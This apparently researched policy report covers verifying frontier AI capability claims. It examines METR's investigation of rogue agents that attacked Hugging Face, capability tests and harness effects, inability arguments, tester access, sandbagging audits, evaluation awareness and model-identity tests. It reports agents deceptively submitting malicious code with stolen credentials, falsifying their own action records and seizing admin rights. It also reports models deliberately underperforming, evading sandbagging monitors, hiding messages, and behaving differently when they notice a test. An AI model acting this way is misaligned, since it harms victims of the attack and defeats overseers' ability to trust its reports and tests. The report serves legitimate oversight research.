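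Before the second visit, the investigators had proposed gathering broader data but said they would be happy to continue with what they had if they could describe its limits clearly. OpenAI chose to continue because gathering the broader data would have taken much longer. After this result, OpenAI invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the search was simpler and looked for any agent on the hacking tasks that had used the main message board during the week of the attack.

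The investigators traced another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that wrote 93 of them, identified the likely author of six more, and could not trace the last one. METR concluded that the agents whose transcripts it had were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it, because many had gaps or ended early. Because the sample was small, the share of all messages traceable to an exact action could be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate of the time lost when agents' workspaces reset gave a similar answer.

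A regulator could copy this method of checking one record against another. However, a sample of the main board's messages would miss any agent that never wrote there, and the agents had other ways to communicate. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the same software system. METR thought this was plausible but did not check it carefully.

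The missing transcripts mattered a great deal. Cotra told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the team's view of the incident changed "in big ways" over the six days, and that they learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If the team had stopped after the second visit, they would have published a much poorer account, even though all the records behind it were genuine.

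#### Whether the records were true

OpenAI said it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR saw no sign that it had. However, in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

Agents had also tried to edit or delete messages on the board. METR saw no attempt succeed, but agents had gained administrator rights over the system by 19 July and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July, so METR could not rule out that they had altered it. If OpenAI had stored a hash of the board out of the agents' reach on 13 July, the investigators could have checked whether anyone later changed the messages already posted by that date.

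The transcripts did not include the time of each action, which made it hard to tell which agents had influenced which. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent saw a clock. They tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time and predicting it from those around it. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

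#### Reading a thousand very long transcripts

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts to 10,000 novels. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, while Anthropic's Clio system sorted 100,000 ordinary conversations for less than $50. The cost of reviewing chatbot logs is therefore a poor guide to the cost of understanding what agents have done.

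The AI readers were not very reliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the attackers' point of view. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the plan. METR saw no evidence that its readers lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

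The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they had to place considerable trust in the AI readers. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody had enough time. Without AI, they could not have covered nearly as much material in six days. A second AI reader from a different company might catch some of the mistakes, although two models can share the same weakness.

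#### The terms of access

Before the investigation, METR had listed what such inquiries need, including, according to The Decoder, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved and search the training data. The investigators got most of the transcripts and talked to nine researchers. They could not run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They could therefore study what the model had done but not what it would do in other circumstances, which an inspector would need to know to judge its capabilities.

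OpenAI also set the scope. The agreement listed seven questions and covered the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The scope did not include the agents' earlier use of message boards, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the causes of their behaviour in training, or the quality of the company's safeguards.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version contained more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. Its review of gpt-oss-120b had worked similarly, under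 a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the text.

There is still a good case for the arrangement. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to disclose this much. OpenAI also twice invited the investigators back when they said their data was incomplete. METR accepted no payment apart from the free computing, and it called the exercise an excellent precedent. METR's report also contains much that OpenAI's does not. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt it gave the agents and the messages they sent each other.

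Critics think the terms were too narrow. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He considered the break-in to OpenAI's own systems more useful for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company was fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, said trade secrets don't justify such limits, since outside experts already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems.

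Both criticisms seem right, and a regulator with legal powers could avoid some of these restrictions. Where the EU's AI Act applies, the Commission can appoint its own experts, decide what they investigate and demand access to the model itself. It would not need the company's permission to write down what it found. But it would have just as many transcripts and few safety staff to read them.

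## What does testing the model directly add to reading its logs?

In the earlier illustration, safeguards stopped 980 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the model fully answered two of the other 20. If inspectors put the same 1,000 requests to a version without safeguards, they would get about 100 full answers and could check whether each one worked. They could also repeat a task many times and give the model tools that no customer had tried. If the model still failed, they would at least know that somebody had seriously tried to get it to succeed.

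### How to build a capability test

A capability test needs a threshold, a set of tasks, some amount of elicitation and a way to score the results. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives an example of a threshold, the "Critical" level for hacking, which is the highest in OpenAI's safety policy. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

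Most developers write their thresholds in words like these. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers and finds that nine set capability thresholds, but only xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. Seven of the twelve commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities when they test it. Providers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code asks for measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, so every provider that signs has to make at least one absence claim about its own model.

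To test for a dangerous capability, testers need tasks that represent it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, uses expert-level hacking problems and simulated networks that a model has to break into from start to finish. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert problems on average. It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts but failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system. The institute notes that its simulations lack some of the defences of real networks, so success against a simulated network may overstate what the model could do against a real one.

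A test's result can depend on how many attempts the model gets. A model that completes the 32 steps one time in five would fail three attempts in a row about half the time. Even ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26%, by the same calculation used to work out what a clean sample of logs can rule out.

Software can score a hacking test by checking whether the attack worked, but nobody can ethically test whether a model's advice produces a working biological weapon. Testers instead use question sets, experts who grade the model's plans, and uplift trials, which compare how well people do a related task with and without the model's help.

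### Why a score is a lower limit

A test covers only the elicitation methods the testers used, but a claim that the model lacks a capability covers every method within budget B. If the successes are real, the model can do at least as well as its best score, and it may do much better with a method nobody has tried.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, got two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with people. A harness is the software that shows the model each position and passes its moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

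With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

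| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

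With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. But the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little, so a tester could not have assumed that each increase in effort would help. With the other harness, effort hardly affected the score.

The Standard runs scored worse than the Provider Adapter runs and cost more, and a larger budget would not have helped an inspector who kept using the Standard harness. An inspector with $25,000 could not have paid for any of the Standard runs but could have paid for any one of the Provider Adapter runs, all of which scored above 96%.

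OpenAI had already identified the problem in July, using an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. With the new settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

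OpenAI has a commercial interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra show that the effect is real. ARC Prize still reports the Standard score so that it can compare every company's models under the same minimal conditions. This makes the ranking fair, but a low score under those conditions is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, so ordinary customers already have the better set-up.

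Tools can widen the gap further. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it run its own code, and Astra wrote a maze solver, a program to predict the movements of patrols, and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which is the performance that matters for a claim that a deployed system lacks a capability. Further training can also raise a model's score, and inspectors who have the weights can train it themselves.

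Refusals also lower scores, because a refused question counts as wrong. In a comparison with a newer model, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of its biology tests. Suppose a model refuses 60% of the questions and gets 75% of the others right. Its raw score is 30%. The 75% is still a guess at what it would score if it answered everything, because the refused questions may be harder than the rest.

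Testers who have a version of the model without refusal training don't have to guess what it could do if it didn't refuse. OpenAI gave SecureBio such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol before release, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. SecureBio also specifies the harness behind its figures. Sol scored about 54% on a test of practical virology knowledge when run without Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents.

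Scores can also be too high, most often because the answers were in the training data. This matters less when the goal is to show that a model lacks a capability, because memorised answers make it look more capable than it is. Failure even on questions the model may have seen is slightly stronger evidence of a real limit.

### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind for an AI model is an inability argument, which tries to show that the model could not cause the harm even if somebody wanted it to. It has four steps:

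1. Choose an easier task that anyone would have to manage in order to do the dangerous one.
2. Elicit the model's best performance on the easier task.
3. Show that the model still fails.
4. Leave a margin for improvements before the next test.

In the earlier harmless example, a model that cannot translate single sentences of Kalamang presumably cannot translate a whole book from it. Testers could check the sentences in an afternoon and would not need to try the book if the model failed.

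**The easier task has to be unavoidable.** If the book also exists in Indonesian, the model can translate that edition instead, so failing on Kalamang sentences doesn't show that it can't translate the book. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can sometimes rule out such alternatives when the concern is people misusing the model, provided the testers understand the possible methods as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to do this for a model acting on its own, which might find a method that no human would consider.

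In biology, the best models have already passed the easier task. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model with CB-1 capability could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capability could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of one of Anthropic's reports, describes CB-1 as a necessary condition for CB-2. Testers could therefore stop if a model failed at CB-1, because it would also fail at CB-2.

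But Anthropic judges that Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in September 2026, has CB-1 capability. The company now has to look for weaknesses in much vaguer skills that have no answer key, such as judging which of several research plans is worth pursuing.

**Testers have to be at least as good at drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities as the people who might misuse it.** They can have an advantage with a closed model if, as Barnett and Thiergart suggest, they can fine-tune it and use a version without safety training while the public gets only monitored access through an API. Once a developer publishes the weights, attackers have the same access and no deadline. Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable human standard for a model acting on its own, so testers would have to draw out nearly everything it can do. The model might also underperform deliberately. According to OpenAI's *Safety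 overview GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra can do this undetected when testers push it to evade monitoring.

*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card for Astra (the report that a developer publishes with a new model), argues that OpenAI has not justified its confidence that the model cannot do steganography, which means hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. The absence of this skill is hard to verify because testers might not notice when a model hides a message successfully.

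A test can show that a model lacks a capability only if the model fails it, and developers are running out of tasks that their best models fail. *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 findings, reports that an early version of the company's Mythos model scored 0.81 and 0.94 out of 1 on two long virology tasks. Those tasks can no longer be used to argue that the model lacks dangerous capabilities. Developers can write harder tasks, but a harder task is less likely to be one that an attacker would have to complete.

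**The margin has to last until the next test.** Part of it has to cover better ways of using the same model. The two settings roughly tripled Sol's score, so a developer who had expected that increase might have acted when the score reached a third of the dangerous level. For Astra at low effort, the better harness multiplied the score by 5.6, and the improved software for GPT-4 Turbo, described earlier, multiplied its success rate by 14. A margin wide enough to cover all these cases would be triggered by any success at all.

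The margin also has to cover the next model. Developers' safety plans rely on weaker "precursor" abilities appearing before the dangerous one, with a large enough gap in computing power between them for developers to stop in time. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can predict the size of this gap, or even be sure that it exists, because both abilities might depend on a third factor and appear together. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly models can improve. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in spring 2026. By September, Astra had reached 62.7% with the less favourable harness. A regulator who tested once a year could have missed the entire increase.

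### Where the argument still works

The inability argument is most convincing for models well behind the frontier, because testers can use a stronger model as a reference. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 could not automate AI research to a dangerous degree partly because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test of that ability. If Mythos 5 is below the threshold, Sonnet 5 very probably is too. Both models had the same tests, so a flaw in a test is less likely to reverse their order than to distort the score of either one. (The ARC results are a warning that a harness may suit one model much better than another.)

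A regulator could use this method for most models on the market by testing one strong model thoroughly and then running a shorter set of comparisons on weaker ones.

When a developer assesses a model by comparing it with a reference model, any mistake about the reference model carries over. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, the early version of Mythos. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that Anthropic therefore wrote no new risk report for Opus 4.8, which inherited Mythos Preview's risk profile. The paper concentrates on the tests of whether the model behaves well, and argues that the card is in places more reassuring than its evidence allows. It does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

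An overall comparison can also hide differences in particular skills. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as below CB-2 and noted that it was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Yet Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *Claude Opus 5* that it beats Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on some tests. He attributes its relative weakness in hacking and biology partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training. If he is right, someone who stole the weights might be able to supply part of that training. The comparison therefore has to use tests of the dangerous skill itself, and it has to be made after fine-tuning if the budget includes fine-tuning.

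### What developers concluded with full access

Even developers, who can use every version of their own models and test them for months, have struggled to show that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) drew on about ten kinds of biological evidence, including trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a weapon, questioning by experts, long virology tasks, and attempts to get around the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for this capability, but released it under a stricter set of protections, ASL-3, because the tests had not settled the question.

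After a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and continued testing.

On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some answers had been in the training data, so it built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and, in the process, found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

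Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It built a chain of attacks that took control of the computer when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the system. These results are hard to dispute because the attacks worked on real software.

OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempted jailbreaks (tricks to get past safeguards), and that it never attacked the surrounding systems in a test where Sol did so 56% of the time. Those figures measure what Astra tends to do, so they aren't evidence that it is less able to attack.

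Anthropic's finding that its models remain below CB-2 rests on much softer evidence. *Section 2* reports that more than a dozen experts gave Mythos Preview's help a median rating of 2 out of 4. In a trial where people wrote virology protocols with the model's help, nobody produced a complete one, and the protocols contained 4.3 critical errors on average. The average had been 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 with the newer Opus 4.6, which suggests that a difference of about one error may mean little. In another trial, no participant produced a plan that experts considered both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

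Anthropic was less confident about later models. In June 2026, it called its finding that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of its system card. It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

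*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model is probably below the threshold but finds the evidence limited. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the tests that mattered most, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In a test of designing RNA sequences, the model could use one million tokens, worth about $50, while people had two to three hours of skilled work, which the reviewers estimate gave them two to ten times the model's resources. They recommend showing how the score changes as the model gets more computing. This seems the right test, because a score that levels off may well show the model's real limit, while one still rising at a million tokens would mean that the limit hasn't been found yet.

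The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a similar version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other dangers. A second group of experts should check a finding that depends so heavily on expert judgement.

### The access outside testers need

Charnock and colleagues set out three levels of access for outside testers, which they believe match the standards in the EU's code of practice. Even the lowest level gives more access than many testers have had.

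- **Level 1** gives testers a version without refusal training, the model's reasoning, and the ability to switch filters on and off. They also get basic information about the training data, the tools and standing instructions in the deployed system, and the developer's own tests. They have at least 20 working days.
- **Level 2** adds grey-box access, including fine-tuning and control over how the model picks words, and a detailed account of how the developer ran its tests.
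- **Level 3** adds white-box access, along with the developer's complete test reports and transcripts. Testers get more than 20 days.

Charnock and colleagues think Level 1 access might suit a minor update and Level 2 a large jump in capability. They would use Level 3 when the decision to release a model depends on the test results, which includes any case where a developer relies on a claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability. They argue that companies could already provide Level 2 access safely. As of January 2026, no outside tester had tried Level 3's access to internals on a closed model.

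Time has been the most obvious shortage. Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had even less time with Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that testers working to such deadlines usually rely on existing benchmarks and simple prompts, and can't build new software around the model or repeat tests that went wrong. The low ARC-AGI-3 scores had been public since spring, but OpenAI didn't publish its explanation for its own model's score until the end of July. An outside team with a week probably would not have found it.

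Background information can save testers some time. For example, if they know that a developer removed virology papers from the training data, they can give the model the papers and see whether its score rises. They also need to know what the developer has already tried. In one assessment, METR received only a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. METR could learn from such a statement whether the findings conflicted outright, but not which methods had worked best. Testers also need time to read the information they receive, so a developer cannot make up for a very short test by providing more of it.

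Testers can also run short of computing, which is easy to overlook. Charnock and colleagues note that limits on how fast a commercial product accepts requests can prevent testers from collecting enough results to be statistically meaningful. The Commission can avoid this by setting a minimum speed in its decision, but someone still has to pay for the computing. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra, which covered one benchmark with two harnesses, cost about $360,000 in total. Testing for hacking, biology and several other dangers with a similar range of set-ups would cost an agency millions of dollars for each model, unless the provider had to supply the computing free.

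Longer tests give the developer more time to change the model, so the version it releases may differ from the one tested during the 20 days. The testers should therefore rerun their best-performing methods on the released version, which would take far less time than finding them did.

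## Could the model or its provider hide a capability from the inspector?

A model can underperform on a capability test on purpose, and a provider can give the inspector something different from what it sells. When a model fails a test, the inspector usually assumes that neither has happened. The two problems need separate checks, because confirming that the tested model is the one customers use doesn't show whether it underperformed on purpose.

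### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is separate from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. A model may recognise a test and still do its best, and a model trained to fail certain questions may do so even if it doesn't recognise the test.

Van der Weij and colleagues had shown by 2024 that models could sandbag, lowering their scores to match those of weaker systems. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) lists deliberate failure on capability tests among the behaviours Apollo has observed since late 2024. In these experiments, the models were pursuing a goal that conflicted with what their developers or users wanted.

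Newer models are better at hiding capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to fail on purpose, it evaded monitors, including some built to catch such sandbagging. OpenAI also gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra obeyed in 60.9% of cases, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. A model with this much control over its reasoning could presumably leave out signs of deliberate failure, so inspectors can't rely on reading the reasoning to detect it.

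There is much less evidence of models sandbagging when nobody has trained or told them to. Before releasing Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic monitored its use inside the company and found no sandbagging. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex reportedly underperformed on purpose occasionally in tests earlier that year, so the behaviour may not be limited to models trained to do it. Anthropic's result is somewhat reassuring, but only about underperformance that its monitoring could recognise.

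### The UK's auditing games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams at the UK's AI Security Institute and its partners, held to find out whether testers could catch a sandbagging model. The red team prepared five models. It trained two to imitate a weaker model unless the input contained a secret trigger. The researchers could use the trigger to prove that the missing ability was still there. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team made two of them behave oddly to mislead the testers.

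The blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks. It had the models' weights and a weak model that it knew to be honest. In the first phase, it spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internals. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows the team's estimate of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

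| Model | What it really was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest and weak | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". The percentages probably overstate the team's confidence, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model. But the team did badly even allowing for that. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, it had caught one of two sandbaggers without accusing any honest model.

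Yew is the most relevant case for a claim that a capability is absent. It was a copy of the weak reference model, padded to look larger, so it lacked the abilities that the testers suspected it of hiding. They had expected a stronger model and treated ordinary mistakes, such as repeating a command that had already failed, as suspicious. An inspector examining a model that lacks a capability could likewise suspect it of hiding that capability.

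Training worked much better than reading transcripts or changing prompts. The blue team fine-tuned some of the models on one worked example of a task and then tested them on the rest of that task. Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with its secret trigger. The team had no time to train Yew and did not get to try training on Oak's hacking exercises, but the researchers found afterwards that training would have raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points. Some honest models improved too, including Baobab, which gained 10 points on difficult science questions. This is why the team kept accusing it.

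A regulator may not need to explain why a model's score rises after fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning is within budget B, the higher score counts whether the training uncovered a hidden ability or taught a new one. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that developers train on the tested task to remove possible sandbagging, even though such training is an imperfect way to detect it.

However, the worked example has to come from the kind of task being tested. Training on other tasks helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but didn't reliably expose a model that underperformed on only one kind of task. Training the models not to refuse didn't help with either sandbagger. Testers can easily write a worked example of a hacking exercise, but nobody should write one for a new biological weapon, so they would have to use a harmless task, which might not be similar enough to work.

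These results come from one blue team and ten models across both games, which is too few to estimate a detection rate. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with a trained-in trigger may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag without being trained to. But direct training may also have made the sandbaggers harder to spot, because they did not need to reason about failing.

### How often models recognise a test

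Current models can often tell a test from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions. After each transcript, the model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about the transcript's origin. The researchers chose the questions that worked best for each model, because questions that worked well for one model could leave another with accuracy close to chance.

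Researchers measured how often a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These scores measure how well models can recognize tests when prompted to do so. During an actual test, a model might never consider whether it is being tested, or might consider it without changing its answers.

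Another measure is how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Apollo Research had only three days to examine Astra for deception and sabotage before the model's release. According to OpenAI, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at extra-high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at maximum effort. Given these rates and the short time, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere.

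These figures are probably too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, which found this awareness in 6.5% of cases by examining the model's internals but in only 0.8% by reading its reasoning.

In May 2026, Apollo argued that evaluators should assume that the model in any black-box test is aware of being evaluated, and that this awareness affects the results. Its best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages about being tested, o3's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they added such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo wants outside testers to have access to the model's full reasoning and internal activations, versions with fewer safeguards, the ability to fine-tune, and any tool the developer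 has for suppressing evaluation awareness.

Apollo's evidence is strong for tests of how a model chooses to behave, but weaker for tests of what it can do. A model that hides misconduct when it suspects a test doesn't necessarily hide its knowledge of biology. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour increased modestly in some tests and other evaluations changed little, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Those experiments included a biology benchmark, which gives some evidence that Opus 4.6 wasn't holding back much of its biology knowledge. But the benchmark tested knowledge, and a model might respond differently to a request to plan an attack.

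Apollo's assumption that a model may have noticed the test is still a sensible precaution for a regulator. It has little downside, while wrongly assuming the model hadn't noticed could leave a dangerous capability undiscovered. But inspectors can't tell from this assumption how much awareness of the test lowered a score, so they need an experiment that changes what the model believes about its situation.

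### Checking that the inspector has the right model

A provider could give inspectors a weaker version of the model, treat their account differently or leave a system out of the inspection. Inspectors with black-box access can test for some of this, for example by comparing answers they get through the provider's access with answers from an ordinary account they opened without identifying themselves.

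Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of this kind. It works as follows.

1. The inspector sends the same prompts to both sources many times.
2. They compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which the words or characters match.
3. They calculate the average number of matches within the first source, within the second, and between the two.
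4. They combine the averages into a distance, D.

D = (average within the first) + (average within the second) − 2 × (average between them)

Suppose, with invented figures, that two answers from the same source match in 12 places on average, but answers from different sources match in only eight. D is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 8), or 8. If both sources used the same model, all three averages would be about 12 and D would be close to zero. To allow for chance, the inspector calculates a limit that D would exceed only 5% of the time if both sets of answers came from the same model.

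The test used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. When the researchers stored the weights less precisely or added a hidden statistical mark to the text, it detected the change at a median rate of 77.4%. It detected a complete change of model every time, except between some models in Meta's Llama family, where the rate was about 75%. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the training data was unrelated to the test prompts. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from Meta's published weights. Each check cost less than a dollar.

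A difference doesn't prove that a provider has cheated. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared providers that offered the same model and found differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they traced to numerical precision and low-level software. *AgentProv* (2026) shows that standing instructions can also make text-based tests produce false alarms about an honest provider. Its method instead compares which tools a model chooses in a set of situations, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions in its experiments.

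A provider that substitutes another model only some of the time is harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues detected a 30% substitution in 85% of cases on average, with false alarms in 1.7%, when the two models were different enough. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that existing tests, once adjusted to tolerate ordinary differences in settings, had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests. Its own method looks for individual answers to which the claimed model assigns unusually low probability, because a change in settings affects the whole batch while a substitute affects only the answers it wrote.

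### What matching answers leave unchecked

An identity test is only as reliable as its reference. The developer's official service is an adequate reference for testing a reseller, and *KBF* (2026) uses one to catch resellers that advertise one model and supply another. If the inspector suspects the developer, the inspector needs a reference that the developer did not choose for the test, such as the public service accessed through ordinary accounts.

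A capability test works best on a version of the model without refusal training. That version's answers should differ from the public model's, and even light fine-tuning detectably changes answers to unrelated prompts, so a test comparing the two would flag an honest provider. It would help to check that the inspector's version with safeguards matches the public service, but a match would not show that the version without safeguards came from the same model. To establish that, the inspector needs training records or the weights.

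A provider might also answer most of the inspector's questions honestly and alter only the few answers that matter. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses this problem for audits of whether a model treats groups of people equally. The chance of catching the provider depends on how many answers it altered and how many the auditor can check independently. If the provider altered 20 of 1,000 answers and the auditor checked a random 50, the auditor would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one altered answer. Checking 150 would raise this to 96%. According to the paper, it is better to design the audit so that the provider can't tailor its changes to the questions.

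Ordinary accounts are useful even to a regulator with strong powers. If the European Commission has the provider switch off logging for an account, that account may be easy to recognise, so the Commission should repeat some harmless questions through accounts that look like everyone else's.

Choosing a favourable model is harder to detect than altering one. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) compares what auditors can catch with different amounts of disclosure. Black-box queries would not reveal that someone had edited a model's weights by hand, but an audit of the training code and data would. If a developer instead trained many models and presented the one with the most favourable result, even retraining it from the same code and data would reveal nothing wrong. Auditors could catch this if the developer had registered in advance how it would choose a model.

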